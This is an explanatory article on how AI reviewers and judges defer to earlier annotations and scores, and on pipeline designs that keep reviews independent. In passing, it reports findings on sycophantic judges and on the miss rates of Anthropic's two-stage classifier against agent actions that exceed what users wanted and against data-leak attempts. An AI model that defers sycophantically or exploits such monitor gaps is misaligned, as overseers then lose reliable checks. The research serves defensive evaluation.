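Second readers followed visible recalls but seemed unaffected by visible decisions not to recall. Among women whom the first reader had cleared, later readers found about 8.0 cancers per 10,000 when the second reader could not see the first reader's decision and 8.4 when they could. Sensitivity was also practically the same, at 82.4% with blind reading and 82.6% without it.

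In England, the harm from letting second readers see the first reader's decision was in false recalls. When the first reader recalled a woman, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time when blind to that decision and 33.0% when able to see it. Seeing the decision removed about one in seven of the disagreements that would have led to another review. Of the women recalled after arbitration, 22.1% had cancer when second readers were blind and 20.6% when they were not. An AI pipeline that sends cases to a person only when its reviewers disagree could lose some human reviews in the same way.

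Differences between centres, rather than blinding, may explain part of the English difference. Most centres used only one of the two methods, and first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blind, even though first readers had no earlier decision to see. The Dutch study switched methods monthly, which makes its comparison fairer, but its published rates imply fewer than 800 cancers, compared with almost 12,000 in England. The two programmes also handled disagreements differently. There is fairly good evidence that second readers follow earlier decisions, but which decisions they follow, and whether more cancers go undetected as a result, may depend on the programme.

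The influence of a decision may also depend on who made it. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined pairs of readers in Scotland, where the second reader could choose whether to see the first reader's decision. Pairs agreed more when the first reader had more experience than the second. It can be sensible for a new reader to trust an experienced one, but the second reading then adds less information. The study found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected, but it could easily have missed a link because it had only 712 detected cancers across 81 pairs and no data on cancers missed at screening.

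## Whether instructions in the prompt reduce deference

A screening programme can hide the first reader's decision from the second, but an AI pipeline may not be able to hide earlier annotations, because they contain useful evidence or are mixed in with the item. The easiest alternative is to leave the annotations in place and tell the reviewer how to treat them.

### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

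Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two additions to GPT-4.1's scoring prompt on a single summary. The first warned the model to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notices, and ended "Metadata MUST NOT influence your judgment." The second required the model to analyse each scoring criterion separately, with evidence, before giving a score. They ran each version of the prompt 100 times without the history and 100 times with each of four earlier scores (1, 2, 3 and 3.9).

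| Prompt | Average score without history | Average score with history | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| With warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |
| With step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |

The warning did not reduce the effect of the history, and step-by-step analysis increased it by about half. The warning raised the average score by about as much without the history as with it, so it made the model more lenient but no more independent. It could easily look effective to someone who saw only the scores with the history, because their average rose from 3.82 to just above the pass mark of 4.

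The step-by-step instruction may not have produced much analysis. Replies grew by only about 50 tokens, or a few dozen words. The reply format also listed the score before the reasons, so the model may have picked a score and then justified it.

The warning did better on the compliance messages, where GPT-4.1 reviewed Llama 3 8B's labels.

| Prompt | Llama's errors corrected, blind | Llama's errors corrected, wrong label shown | Correct blind verdicts that changed to a wrong label |
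|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.6% | 11.3% | 17 of 167 (10.2%) |
| With warning | 29.7% | 22.5% | 7 of 163 (4.3%) |
| With step-by-step analysis | 36.9% | 22.5% | 20 of 149 (13.4%) |

The last column covers the 219 messages that Llama had classified correctly. With the warning, GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages was 74.4% whether or not it saw a wrong label. The 95% interval for the change runs from −5.0 to +4.6 points, so wrong labels could still do some harm, but the improvement over the ordinary prompt was significant.

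The warning only partly worked on Llama's real errors. GPT-4.1 corrected 50 of the 222 errors when it had the warning and saw the label, about as many as with the ordinary prompt and no label. It corrected 66 with the warning and no label. The new prompt therefore worked best in blind review, even though most of its wording concerned metadata that a blind reviewer never sees.

Kapetanovic and colleagues did not repeat either test on new items. They tested only one model, on one labeling task and one scoring task, so their results don't show why the warning helped with labels but not with scores.

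### Why a flat response can hide a bias

A developer might test the warning by changing the earlier score and checking whether the new score changes with it. In that test, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.27 points for each extra point in the earlier score without the warning, and by almost nothing with it.

Yet the average with the warning was 0.46 points below the blind score. A flat response means only that every earlier score has the same effect, which can be large. The next table, calculated from the published averages and slopes, shows how far the history moved GPT-4.1 from its blind score.

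| Prompt | After an earlier score of 1 | After an earlier score of 3.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.82 | −0.05 |
| With warning | −0.45 | −0.47 |
| With step-by-step analysis | −1.38 | +0.09 |

The warning evened out the penalty across earlier scores. A draft with an earlier score of 1 lost less than it did without the warning, but a draft that had narrowly failed lost almost half a point instead of almost nothing. That could do more harm than good in a revision loop, where drafts that narrowly failed are probably the most likely to deserve a pass next time.

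The remaining penalty could come from the revision notice, the attempt number or the presence of any score at all. If the penalty is the same for every earlier score, it can be detected only by comparison with a blind review, because changing the score would have no effect on it.

### Warnings about a particular kind of evidence

Some narrower warnings have worked better. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges pairs of answers in which the wrong answer cited invented studies and institutions. A warning about false authority raised accuracy from 79% to 91% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 51% to 75% for Gemma 4. A warning about majority opinion, which resembles an earlier verdict more closely, raised accuracy by 0.6 to 5.6 percentage points. The three judges were already right at least 88% of the time in that test, so they had less room to improve.

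In the authority test, the citations always accompanied the wrong answer. A judge that marked down every answer with a citation would have scored perfectly, so the test can't distinguish better judgement from blanket distrust. A code reviewer with the same habit would ignore a scanner's correct alerts along with its mistakes.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Follow-Up Effect*, found signs of such overcorrection in models that approve or deny requests such as refunds and insurance claims. Each request lacked one required item, such as proof of purchase, and the customer then claimed to have it. The models approved some of these requests even though the prompt already labelled the customer's words as unverified. A general instruction that everything the customer writes is unverified kept wrong approvals after an initial denial to 5.2% or less for three of four model families.

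That instruction did not reduce approvals of the clearly eligible requests in the test, but it made Claude Haiku 5.5 approve fewer requests in which the company's own records confirmed the missing item. The model apparently gave less weight to evidence that the instruction didn't cover.

### Rewording, quoting and removing notes

Liu and Gao tried four changes to how their code auditors received the analyser's notes. They first tested these changes on DeepSeek Flash with reasoning turned off.

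| Change | What the model received | Detection under false assurances |
|---|---|---|
| Reframing | Each assurance reworded as a claim "to verify" | Rose from 64% to 82% |
| Quoting | An instruction to quote the relevant code before relying on a note | Rose by 11 points, not significant |
| Provenance | The text of every line that a note cited | No effect |
| Removal | The operations and concerns, without any assurances | No effect |

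The provenance result is striking because the evidence against the false note was right beside it, yet the model did not use it.

Another surprise is that removing false assurances didn't help. The assurances had replaced true concerns, so removing them left those operations on the list with no comment. Perhaps most of the harm came from losing the true concerns. Or the model may have treated an operation without a concern as safe, which would mean it was deferring to the absence of a comment.

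When the notes were true, removing the assurances lowered detection by 10 points. A true assurance can help a reviewer find a defect by showing where a check stops. For example, a note that line 11 of the GPAC function rejects values above 255 might lead the reviewer to ask what rejects values below zero. The break-even rule for showing annotations can favour withholding a tool's assurances when missed defects would do serious harm, but this result shows why a designer should first measure how much withholding them lowers detection.

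### How choosing the best prompt inflates its result

Reframing led the model to catch 16 more vulnerable functions and miss only one it had caught before, a significant gain even after a correction for testing several changes. Liu and Gao then tried it on new pairs of functions, 66 of which had false assurances. Detection rose from 38% to 45%, with ten functions gained and five lost, but the increase was not significant (*p* = 0.30).

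Measured gains are partly luck, so the instruction with the highest measured gain tends to be one that got lucky, and that luck does not carry over to new items. Suppose four instructions each truly raise detection by 5 points, and each test result is typically off by about 4.5 points in either direction. The best of the four will show a gain of nearly 10 points on average, but only 5 on new data. Correcting the *p*-value for four tests makes a false discovery less likely, but it doesn't shrink the inflated estimate.

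The same thing can happen with a single instruction if a developer keeps it only when it passes a test. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) includes a calculation for a harmful change when the test's standard error is as large as the harm. If an instruction lowers accuracy by 5 points and the standard error is 5 points, it will pass about one test in six, and in those tests it will appear to raise accuracy by about 2.6 points on average.

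Prompts are quick to write, so developers can try dozens. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, examined 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments about different social groups. The best one raised accuracy on the worst-served group by 1.9 points. If none of the 36 had been better than the original prompt, the best one would still have appeared to gain 2.7 points on average by chance.

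Selection probably doesn't explain all of the 18-point gain from reframing. If none of the four changes had any effect, the best would probably have shown a gain of only about 5 points. In the second test the gain was 8 points, with a rough 95% interval of −4 to +19 based on the published counts, so reframing may still have a useful effect. The new functions in that test also differed from the earlier ones. They could be up to twice as long and contain any type of defect, and false assurances did slightly less harm on them. The best estimate for new code is the 8-point gain, but it is quite uncertain whether there is any gain at all.

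### Writing the evidence before the verdict

Tapwal and colleagues proposed a stricter procedure called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note. It may not change the notes afterwards. It then scores the summaries from the notes alone and combines the scores into a verdict. The labels remain visible throughout, so they could still influence the notes.

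The main result comes from judges that gave a verdict under swapped labels and then received the correct ones. The five models changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts with the ordinary prompt, but only 5% to 22% with evidence locking.

Much of this stability may come from ties. The paired summaries were paraphrases, and two people who compared 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. Judges with locked evidence answered "tie" for 82% to 94% of pairs, while judges with the ordinary prompt never did. Locking therefore gave the right answer on these pairs, but a judge that called every pair a tie would have done so too. Tapwal and colleagues also tested pairs in which one summary was much better, but do not report those results separately for evidence locking.

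It is also unclear whether the labels caused the instability under the ordinary prompt. The table shows how often each judge chose the first summary.

| Judge | No labels | First summary labelled as a language model's | Labels swapped | Uninformative badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
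| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% |
| Zephyr 7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

A judge that favoured the "language model" label should have switched to the second summary when the labels were swapped, but all five judges still chose the first in most cases. This looks like a preference for position that appears once the prompt contains labels of any kind. However, Tapwal and colleagues say they randomised the order of the summaries, which should have cancelled it out. Their interpretation is also inconsistent. The main text says the swapped labels had almost no effect, while the appendix says the judges followed them.

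Mistral and Zephyr chose the first summary every time under both arrangements of the labels. Yet after seeing the correct labels, they changed 76% and 82% of their verdicts, respectively. If these figures come from the same pairs, the labels can't easily explain the changes, and the second request may have caused many of them. In that case, evidence locking mainly makes a judge less likely to change its verdict when asked again, which would be useful in a review chain but isn't the same as making the judge ignore labels.

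All five judges are old models with only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and nobody has shown the same effect in a current model. The missing confidence intervals matter less, since each model judged 1,000 pairs.

Asking the judges to consider the same four criteria without writing locked notes gave much less protection. These judges rated 71% to 84% of pairs as ties when the summaries were unlabelled, but only 8% to 22% when the first summary was labelled "language model". The reply format put the verdict before the explanation, as in the scoring test with GPT-4.1. Writing the evidence first may provide the protection, but no experiment has isolated that step.

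*Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (Fahad, Asif and Tawhid, 2026) tests a similar method on code smells, which are signs of poor design such as an overlong function. Misleading prompts included a claim that the code was clean, for example because it had passed a static analyser without warnings. Two small models agreed with the claim 79% to 100% of the time. Agreement fell to between 21% and 69% when the prompt described the claim as unverified and required the models to work through a checklist first.

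The misleading prompts also told the models to answer "none", whereas the new prompt presented the claim as a comment by the person who submitted the code. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing a direct order rather than from making the models less likely to accept a claim. Less agreement also doesn't always mean better judgement. For one type of smell, Qwen's agreement fell from 95% to 23%, but only 18% of the code it then flagged had the smell.

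### Using instructions in a pipeline

An instruction is most likely to work when it states a rule with no exceptions. For example, a customer's unsupported claim never counts as proof of purchase, so a reviewer can always discount it. But a scanner's alert or another model's verdict is usually right some of the time, so a reviewer told to disregard it will also lose good evidence. In these cases, the instruction has to make the reviewer check the claim, and neither the quoting instruction nor the reframed notes did that reliably.

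A prompt that works on one model may also fail on the next. Marchenko and Somov took four prompts with significant gains on one model and ran them on two others. None of the gains held, and three of the eight results were significant losses. Their prompts dealt with classification rather than earlier verdicts, but the finding is reason enough to retest any warning after a model upgrade.

The warning in the scoring experiment added only 6% to the number of tokens, so trying one takes little extra compute. A test of such a warning should use new items with both true and false marks, and compare the annotated review with a blind review under the same new prompt. No instruction tested so far can be relied on to make a reviewer judge as if it had not seen an earlier verdict.

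## How to build review stages that stay independent

A reviewer can't defer to a score it never receives, and instructions don't reliably make it ignore what it has read, so it is safer for the program that runs the pipeline to control what each reviewer sees and when. In the GPAC example from earlier, a scanner and a first AI reviewer have already commented on the function, and the team wants a second AI reviewer whose verdict adds information.

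*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts such rules by how strongly they are enforced. A prompt-only rule is a request to the model. With a code-checked rule, the program tests the model's reply and rejects or repairs a bad one. A capability-bound rule can't be broken, because the model lacks the means to break it. Telling a reviewer to disregard earlier scores is a prompt-only rule. The rule becomes capability-bound if the scores are left out of what the reviewer sees. In the 40 open-source agent systems the paper covers, two-thirds of the constraints in prompts were prompt-only.

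### Passing on facts and withholding judgements

The team's first job is to list every field that arrives with the item, including fields that nobody thinks of as opinions. In the scoring experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, for example, simply noting that a text was a revision lowered one text's average score. The table shows one way to divide the fields for the GPAC function.

| Field | When the second reviewer gets it |
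|---|---|
| The function, the surrounding code and the review policy | At the start |
| The programmer's statement of what the change is for | At the start |
| The programmer's claims that the code is safe or tested | After a blind verdict |
| The scanner's locations and concerns | After a blind verdict |
| A record of which code the scanner examined | Together with the scanner's alerts |
| Assurances from the scanner or first reviewer | After a separate check |
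| Severity scores and earlier verdicts | Never; they go straight to the step that merges verdicts |
| The author's job title, the attempt number and revision notices | Never |

One test for a doubtful field is whether it would be the same if the earlier reviewer had reached the opposite verdict. "The function reads pps_id from a file" passes, but "pps_id looks adequately checked" fails.

Weng and colleagues divided the work in this way to find which checks were missing around calls to language models. Four AI agents worked on each call in separate contexts. The first described what the call was for, without mentioning how the code checked the reply. The second saw only this description and listed the checks the call needed. The third saw only the code and listed the checks it contained, and the fourth compared the two lists. Weng and colleagues kept the agents apart because an analyst who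 reads the code first tends to overlook the checks it lacks. The comparison showed that 63% of the needed checks were missing or inadequate.

Information could leak only through the description, so the first agent had to confirm that every statement in it would remain true if the programmers replaced all the existing checks. Human reviewers who couldn't see the code then examined the description and the list of needed checks.

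Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar division in a classifier that decides whether a coding agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a branch. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the output of the agent's tools or the agent's explanations, which might include a claim that the user had implicitly approved the action. Including this material made the classifier worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Removing the user's messages as well gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

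Anthropic accepts that withholding the tool output deprives the classifier of some context. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Some of that context can come from a more reliable source than the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company later gave the classifier more facts, such as whether a repository is public and what state its files are in. On test cases from an outside company, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, although Anthropic had used some of those cases to make the changes.

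A reviewer can also trust a factual record too much. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested judges on deciding whether documents were up to date. When the prompt included a record about the documents, the judges missed problems they had caught from the texts alone. After three of the judges were warned that the record might be incomplete, they caught most of these problems again, but their false alarms also returned to about the earlier level. They had apparently switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts, without weighing the two case by case. The reviewer should therefore receive the scanner's coverage record with the alerts, after reading the code.

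### Recording a verdict before the reveal

The second reviewer now judges the function without the annotations. It records a verdict and quotes the lines that support it. The program then reveals the scanner's alerts, prompts the reviewer for a final verdict and stores both verdicts. This requires a second turn for each annotated item, but it gives the log a blind and an annotated verdict that can be compared to measure deference.

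Liu and Gao tested this order, which they call commit-first, on DeepSeek Flash without reasoning. The model first did a blind audit, then received the notes and was told that they came from a tool that was sometimes wrong. It had to quote the code behind any note that mattered and keep its verdict unless a note it had confirmed gave a concrete reason to change. With true notes, accuracy rose by 0.05 compared with showing the notes from the start (*p* = 0.023). None of the other methods made true notes measurably useful. Under false assurances, accuracy also rose by 0.05, but not significantly.

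The small gain against false assurances may be close to the most the method can deliver. A blind verdict can protect a finding the reviewer has already made, but if the reviewer overlooked the missing condition in GPAC, a false note that the condition exists matches the verdict it already gave. In Liu and Gao's main data, false assurances lowered this model's detection rate only about five points below its blind rate, so perfect protection would have recovered only that much. The commit-first result comes from a different set of functions, which Liu and Gao used for exploration, and they did not repeat the experiment on their final test set.

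The reviewer's own ability limits the method in other tasks too. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026), a commit-first judge wrote its own solution to a programming task before scoring other programs against it. On one task with an ordinary judge, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another were faulty but rated highly. The commit-first judge gave no faulty program a high rating. On another task, the commit-first judge's own solution was wrong, and the number of highly rated faulty programs rose from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other.

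Gozel suggests testing the judge before adopting the method by having it attempt the tasks a few times and scoring its answers with hidden tests. This cost about 3 pence for one judge and 15 pence for another. The more expensive judge solved the first task in only one of three attempts, so commit-first judging may have worked there partly because the solution it committed to happened to be correct. A code-review team could similarly measure how many known defects its reviewer finds when reviewing blind.

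Having the judge commit to its own answer before seeing the one it is judging seems to be rare in practice. Gozel examined the default judge prompts in eight widely used evaluation frameworks, and none of the 24 prompts where this method made sense used it. Nine told the judge to work through the problem step by step, but with the answer it was judging already in view.

The reviewer also needs access to the code when it makes the final decision. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 compared pairs of answers. They agreed with human preferences about 76% of the time when they wrote down their evidence and gave a verdict in the same call. When a second call had to decide from the written evidence alone, agreement fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, and the verdict changed more often when the answers swapped places. The two-call procedure changed several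 things at once, but the most likely explanation is that the written evidence left out details that mattered. With Claude, the two-call procedure also used more than twice as many output tokens.

The program should not ask for a fresh review each time it reveals new information to the reviewer. Song describes an earlier experiment in which a second round of review by the same model increased false positives by 62%. A narrower question, such as whether a particular alert gives a reason to change the verdict, gives the reviewer less opportunity to add false positives.

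### What people do when the marks come later

Readers in breast screening have long followed a similar order, normally interpreting a mammogram before turning on the CAD marks. Psychologists compared this order with showing the marks immediately. They trained 20 students to recognise cancers and, in each condition, showed them 1,000 mammograms, a tenth of which contained a cancer. The students missed 29% of the cancers when the marks appeared with the image and 21% when the marks appeared after they had given a first answer. False alarms did not differ significantly.

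The benefit of reading first came from cancers where the computer's mark was in the wrong place. The order made no significant difference for cancers with no mark. When the mark was correct, the students missed more cancers by reading first (11% instead of 6%), apparently because they stood by some of their wrong first answers. Commit-first review has the same weakness, so the final question to an AI reviewer should require it to examine each alert.

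Letting the reviewer choose whether to see the marks worked less well. In another experiment by the same psychologists, students chose to see the marks on only 34% of images. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the marks always appeared, though they made far fewer false alarms.

In *Suspicious minds* (2020), Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman tested marks that appeared only when the reader clicked on a suspicious spot. Volunteers searched artificial images for clusters of bright specks, and the marks did not significantly change their sensitivity or the number of false positives. In a second experiment, some images also carried an overall score from 1 to 10. The volunteers spent longer on images with high scores. On images scored above 7, they made at least a third more false positives than on the same images without a score. Hiding marks until a reader asks for them is therefore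 not enough if a score for the whole item remains visible.

Forensic scientists have a stricter procedure called sequential unmasking. In 2008, Dan Krane and colleagues proposed that DNA analysts record their interpretation of a crime scene sample before they see the suspect's profile. A mixed or degraded sample can fit several people, so an analyst who knows the suspect's profile may see it in ambiguous data. A later version, linear sequential unmasking, lets analysts revise their first interpretation but restricts the changes and requires a record of them. Review pipelines can likewise have reviewers record a judgment before they see earlier annotations, and log any changes they make afterward.

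The radiologist Filippo Pesapane recommends much the same to trainees in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, where he calls the order of reading "a clinical decision, not an interface preference". He also tells them to write one line whenever they overrule the AI or it overrules them, because after a year these lines show where the tool fails in their own department.

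Radiologists who know that marks will follow may be less careful at first. AI pipelines have an advantage because the first prompt can leave out any mention of later annotations, so the reviewer has no reason to count on them.

### Checking earlier claims in a separate call

The scanner's assurances need a different treatment, because reading the code first did little against false ones. Liu and Gao got a better result by having a separate model call check the scanner's claims. This call receives the function and a numbered list of the claims, and must quote the code that decides each one and label it confirmed, refuted or unclear. The main audit then receives the confirmed claims as ordinary notes, the unclear ones with a warning, and the refuted ones in a list of claims that the code contradicts.

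Listing the refuted claims raised DeepSeek Flash's accuracy under false assurances from 0.59 to 0.72 on the exploratory functions. Hiding those claims instead raised it by only 0.06. Liu and Gao then settled their hypotheses before running the version with the list once on 300 new pairs of functions.

| Model | Accuracy under false assurances | Functions gained and lost | Change in accuracy with true notes |
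|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash, no reasoning | 0.54 → 0.66 (*p* = 0.002) | 23 gained, 6 lost | 0.00, on both versions |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.78 → 0.84 (*p* = 0.13) | 15 gained, 7 lost | −0.05, on vulnerable functions |

This is the best-tested remedy for false assurances so far, but it clearly worked for only one model. The second row is consistent with either a smaller benefit or none. DeepSeek disputed a note in twice as many answers once it had the check's results, while Qwen-Plus disputed notes no more often than before.

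Part of the gain may come from an unintended hint. Every false assurance in the experiment concerned the operations affected by the repair. Telling the auditor that the code contradicts the claim "pps_id is checked for negative values" nearly identifies the bug. This would explain why listing refuted claims helped more than hiding them. A real scanner will also make false claims about harmless operations, and refuting those could lead the auditor to look for problems that don't exist. A test that mixed both types would give a better estimate of the benefit in practice.

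As a checker, the same model confirmed 90% of true assurances and refuted 2%. It refuted 76% of false ones and confirmed 10%. If five of every 100 assurances from a tool are false, the checker will confirm about 86, of which an average of 0.5 will be false. The share of false assurances is therefore about 0.6% among those confirmed, down from 5% among all 100. But the checker will also refute about six assurances, including two true ones, so the auditor should see the quoted line beside each refutation as well as the label.

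Assurances should go to the checker first. The same checker refuted 45% of true concerns, so sending it the scanner's alarms could discard many real ones. Most models also already examine alarms during the audit. Liu and Gao checked both types of claim together, so the effect of checking only assurances is unknown.

A separate check doubles the number of calls, although the checking call produces only a short list. Adding a blind verdict to the same conversation takes three turns, and on the exploratory functions this combination gained 0.06 under false assurances, less than the check alone. The model may have underused the refutations because it was told to keep the earlier verdict. A team that wants both could run the blind review and the audit with checked notes as separate calls, then merge the two verdicts, though Liu and Gao did not test this.

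### Sampling the items nobody flagged

If later reviewers look only at flagged items, none of these steps helps catch a defect that no earlier stage flagged. Designers can estimate how many such defects there are by sending a random sample of unflagged items to blind review.

Suppose the team expects about 2% of unflagged items to contain a problem and wants to estimate this rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. The usual formula for the sample size is

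*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

where *p* is the expected rate and *d* is the margin of error. With *p* = 0.02 and *d* = 0.01, the answer is 753 items, which should contain about 15 problems. Halving the margin to half a point takes four times as many, or about 3,012. At the $15 to $25 per review that Anthropic quotes for its code-review product, 753 reviews would cost roughly $11,000 to $19,000. A small team might therefore spread the sample over a year.

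A smaller sample can be enough to show that the rate is below 2%. If the true rate were 2%, a sample of 149 items would contain no problems less than 5% of the time, so a team that checks 149 items thoroughly and finds none can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. However, even if the true rate is only 1%, there is a 78% chance that the sample will contain at least one problem, and the team will then need the larger sample.

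A 2% problem rate among unflagged items can mean that the first stage misses a large share of all problems. Suppose the first stage flags 1,000 of 10,000 items, and 300 of those flags are right. If 2% of the other 9,000 items have a problem, the first stage missed 180 problems and its sensitivity is 300 ÷ 480, or about 63%. If the 2% estimate has a margin of error of one percentage point either way, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 53% to 77%.

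These calculations treat the blind review as perfect, which it won't be. If the blind reviewer catches 70% of the problems in the sample and wrongly flags 5% of the sound items, it will flag about 47 of the 753 items. Only about 11 of those flags will be right, so someone has to confirm each one. The confirmed problems will make up 1.4% of the sample, and the team has to divide that by 0.7 to recover the true rate of 2%. Keeping the same margin of error after this correction takes a sample of about 1,080 items.

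The 70% is uncertain, and it should be measured on problems as difficult as those the first stage misses. Some AI reviewers do much worse. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older models on scientific papers with 145 planted errors. Both found only a small fraction, and adding a one-sentence instruction to verify the content roughly doubled the number they found.

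The sampled items should go into the same queue as flagged ones, with no sign of where they came from. A label such as "random sample of cleared items" would itself suggest that the item is fine. Mixing the two also helps human reviewers, who miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 search experiment, people missed 7% of the targets when half the images had one and 30% when only one in 100 did.

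A team also benefits from sampling the code the scanner examined separately from the code it skipped. If most of the missed problems are in the skipped code, the team needs wider coverage more than a better reviewer.

### Merging the verdicts

Once two reviewers have judged an item separately, the pipeline needs a rule for combining their verdicts. It can stop the item if either reviewer flags it, stop it only if both do, or send disagreements to a third reviewer.

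In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 items, 500 are defective. Each of two blind reviewers misses 20% of the defects and wrongly flags 10% of the sound items. Their errors overlap somewhat, so both miss the same 8% of the defects and wrongly flag the same 3% of the sound items. A third reviewer is as accurate on the disputed items as the first two are on average.

| Rule | Defects caught, out of 500 | Sound items stopped, out of 9,500 | Items for the third reviewer |
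|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer only | 400 | 950 | 0 |
| Either flags | 460 | 1,615 | 0 |
| Both flag | 340 | 285 | 0 |
| Third reviewer settles disagreements | 436 | 418 | 1,450 |

The two simple rules mostly change the threshold for stopping an item. Stopping an item when either reviewer flags it catches more defects but stops more sound items, and requiring both flags does the reverse. Adjudication catches more defects and stops fewer sound items than a single reviewer because it brings in new information, but it requires 1,450 additional reviews.

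The best rule depends on how much worse a missed defect is than a wrongly stopped item. If it is ten times as bad, adjudication by a third reviewer gives the lowest total loss, provided that each extra review adds less than about 0.57 times the loss from a wrongly stopped item. If a missed defect is more than 50 times as bad, it is better to stop everything that either of the first two reviewers flags, even if the third review would add no loss.

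The weakest assumption is the third reviewer's accuracy, because items on which the first two reviewers disagree are probably harder than average. If the third reviewer catches only 70% of the disputed defects and wrongly flags 20% of the disputed sound items, the pipeline catches 424 defects and stops 551 sound items, which is still better than one reviewer on both counts.

Anthropic's classifier for coding agents, for example, blocks an action only if two stages both flag it. The first stage quickly answers yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage looks at the same information and reasons before deciding. According to Anthropic, the first stage alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions and miss 6.6% of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Both stages together block 0.4% of harmless actions but miss 17% of those that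 went too far. The 17% figure is imprecise because the test set contained only 52 such actions. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 1.8% to 5.7%.

Wrong flags do more harm when each one triggers a revision. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) studied pipelines in which one model answers a question, a reviewer accepts or rejects the answer, and the model revises rejected answers. When a model reviewed its own work, it detected the most errors, but the final answers were no more accurate. A cheaper reviewer from another model family improved accuracy the most. In such a pipeline, letting either reviewer stop an item may do more harm than the table suggests.

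Weng and colleagues used adjudication to check their AI agents' work. Two people labelled each item without seeing the other's label, and a third settled disagreements after reading both sets of reasons. The first two disagreed on only 604 of 17,428 judgements. In a review pipeline, the adjudicator can also record a blind verdict before reading the reasons.

All these rules lose value if the second reviewer sees the first verdict. If the second reviewer always agrees with that verdict, every row of the table becomes the same as the first row, and no disagreements reach the third reviewer.

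### Planting wrong annotations

Even if a pipeline worked well in testing, its reviewers can become more deferential to earlier annotations after a model upgrade or prompt change. The team can check for this by planting wrong annotations on items whose true status it knows.

A reasonable test would use 100 functions with known defects and their repaired versions. The reviewer would judge each function twice without annotations, to show how often its verdict changes by chance. It would then judge each defective function two more times, once with a false assurance and, separately, once with an empty list of alerts from a scanner that covered the code. It would judge each repaired function once more, with a false alarm. This takes 700 reviews. If false assurances overturn 10 of 100 correct verdicts, the 95% interval for that rate is about 5% to 17%, before accounting for chance changes. The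 test would therefore detect only a large increase in deference.

The copies with planted labels must not affect real decisions. A fabricated "safe" label could otherwise lead someone to merge vulnerable code, or end up in the history that later reviewers see. The simplest solution is to run the copies through the same prompts and models in a separate project, where nothing can be merged, and to delete the labels afterwards.

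An experiment with human reviewers shows how to test reviewers safely with planted dangerous requests. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the request never ran the command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A test given only at the start of a session would have missed this decline.

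An audit can probably plant several errors in the work under review, which reduces the number of items it needs, but it is safer to plant only one wrong annotation per item. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a benchmark with four planted errors in each copy of a scientific paper. AI reviewers found a given error 47% of the time when the most serious of the other three was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant, so a blatant error did not noticeably distract them from the rest. Wrong annotations may behave differently, because a reviewer that catches one has good reason to distrust the others.

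Planted annotations also complement the log of blind and final verdicts. The team knows the right answers in a planted test, but rarely learns which logged verdicts were right. The log covers real work, while the planted set is small and somewhat artificial.

### When to show annotations from the start

Blind review takes time and can withhold useful information from the reviewer, so some pipelines work better without it. The clearest case is when a tool is much better than the reviewer. Anthropic ran its classifier on the same dangerous commands it had shown to the testers. The classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 (89%), including 800 that a person had approved. Letting either the classifier or the person block a command would have raised the total only to 943. A person who always followed the classifier would have caught over six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. The comparison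 contained only dangerous commands, though, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones such a person would have blocked.

A good tool can also make up for a reviewer's lack of experience. Pesapane cites a study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate closer to that of breast specialists.

Annotations can also direct attention to the right place. The students who saw correct marks from the start missed about half as many of those cancers as the students who saw the marks later. If a long file has one vulnerable line, a reviewer that isn't told where the scanner flagged it may never look closely at that line. A reviewer triaging alerts needs the annotation, because its job is to judge a particular alarm.

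Speed matters most when delay is harmful or the volume is very large. A blind verdict, a check of the claims and an audit with the checked notes take three calls, while an ordinary review takes one. For a spam filter that handles millions of messages, the two extra calls per message could cost more than the additional catches are worth.

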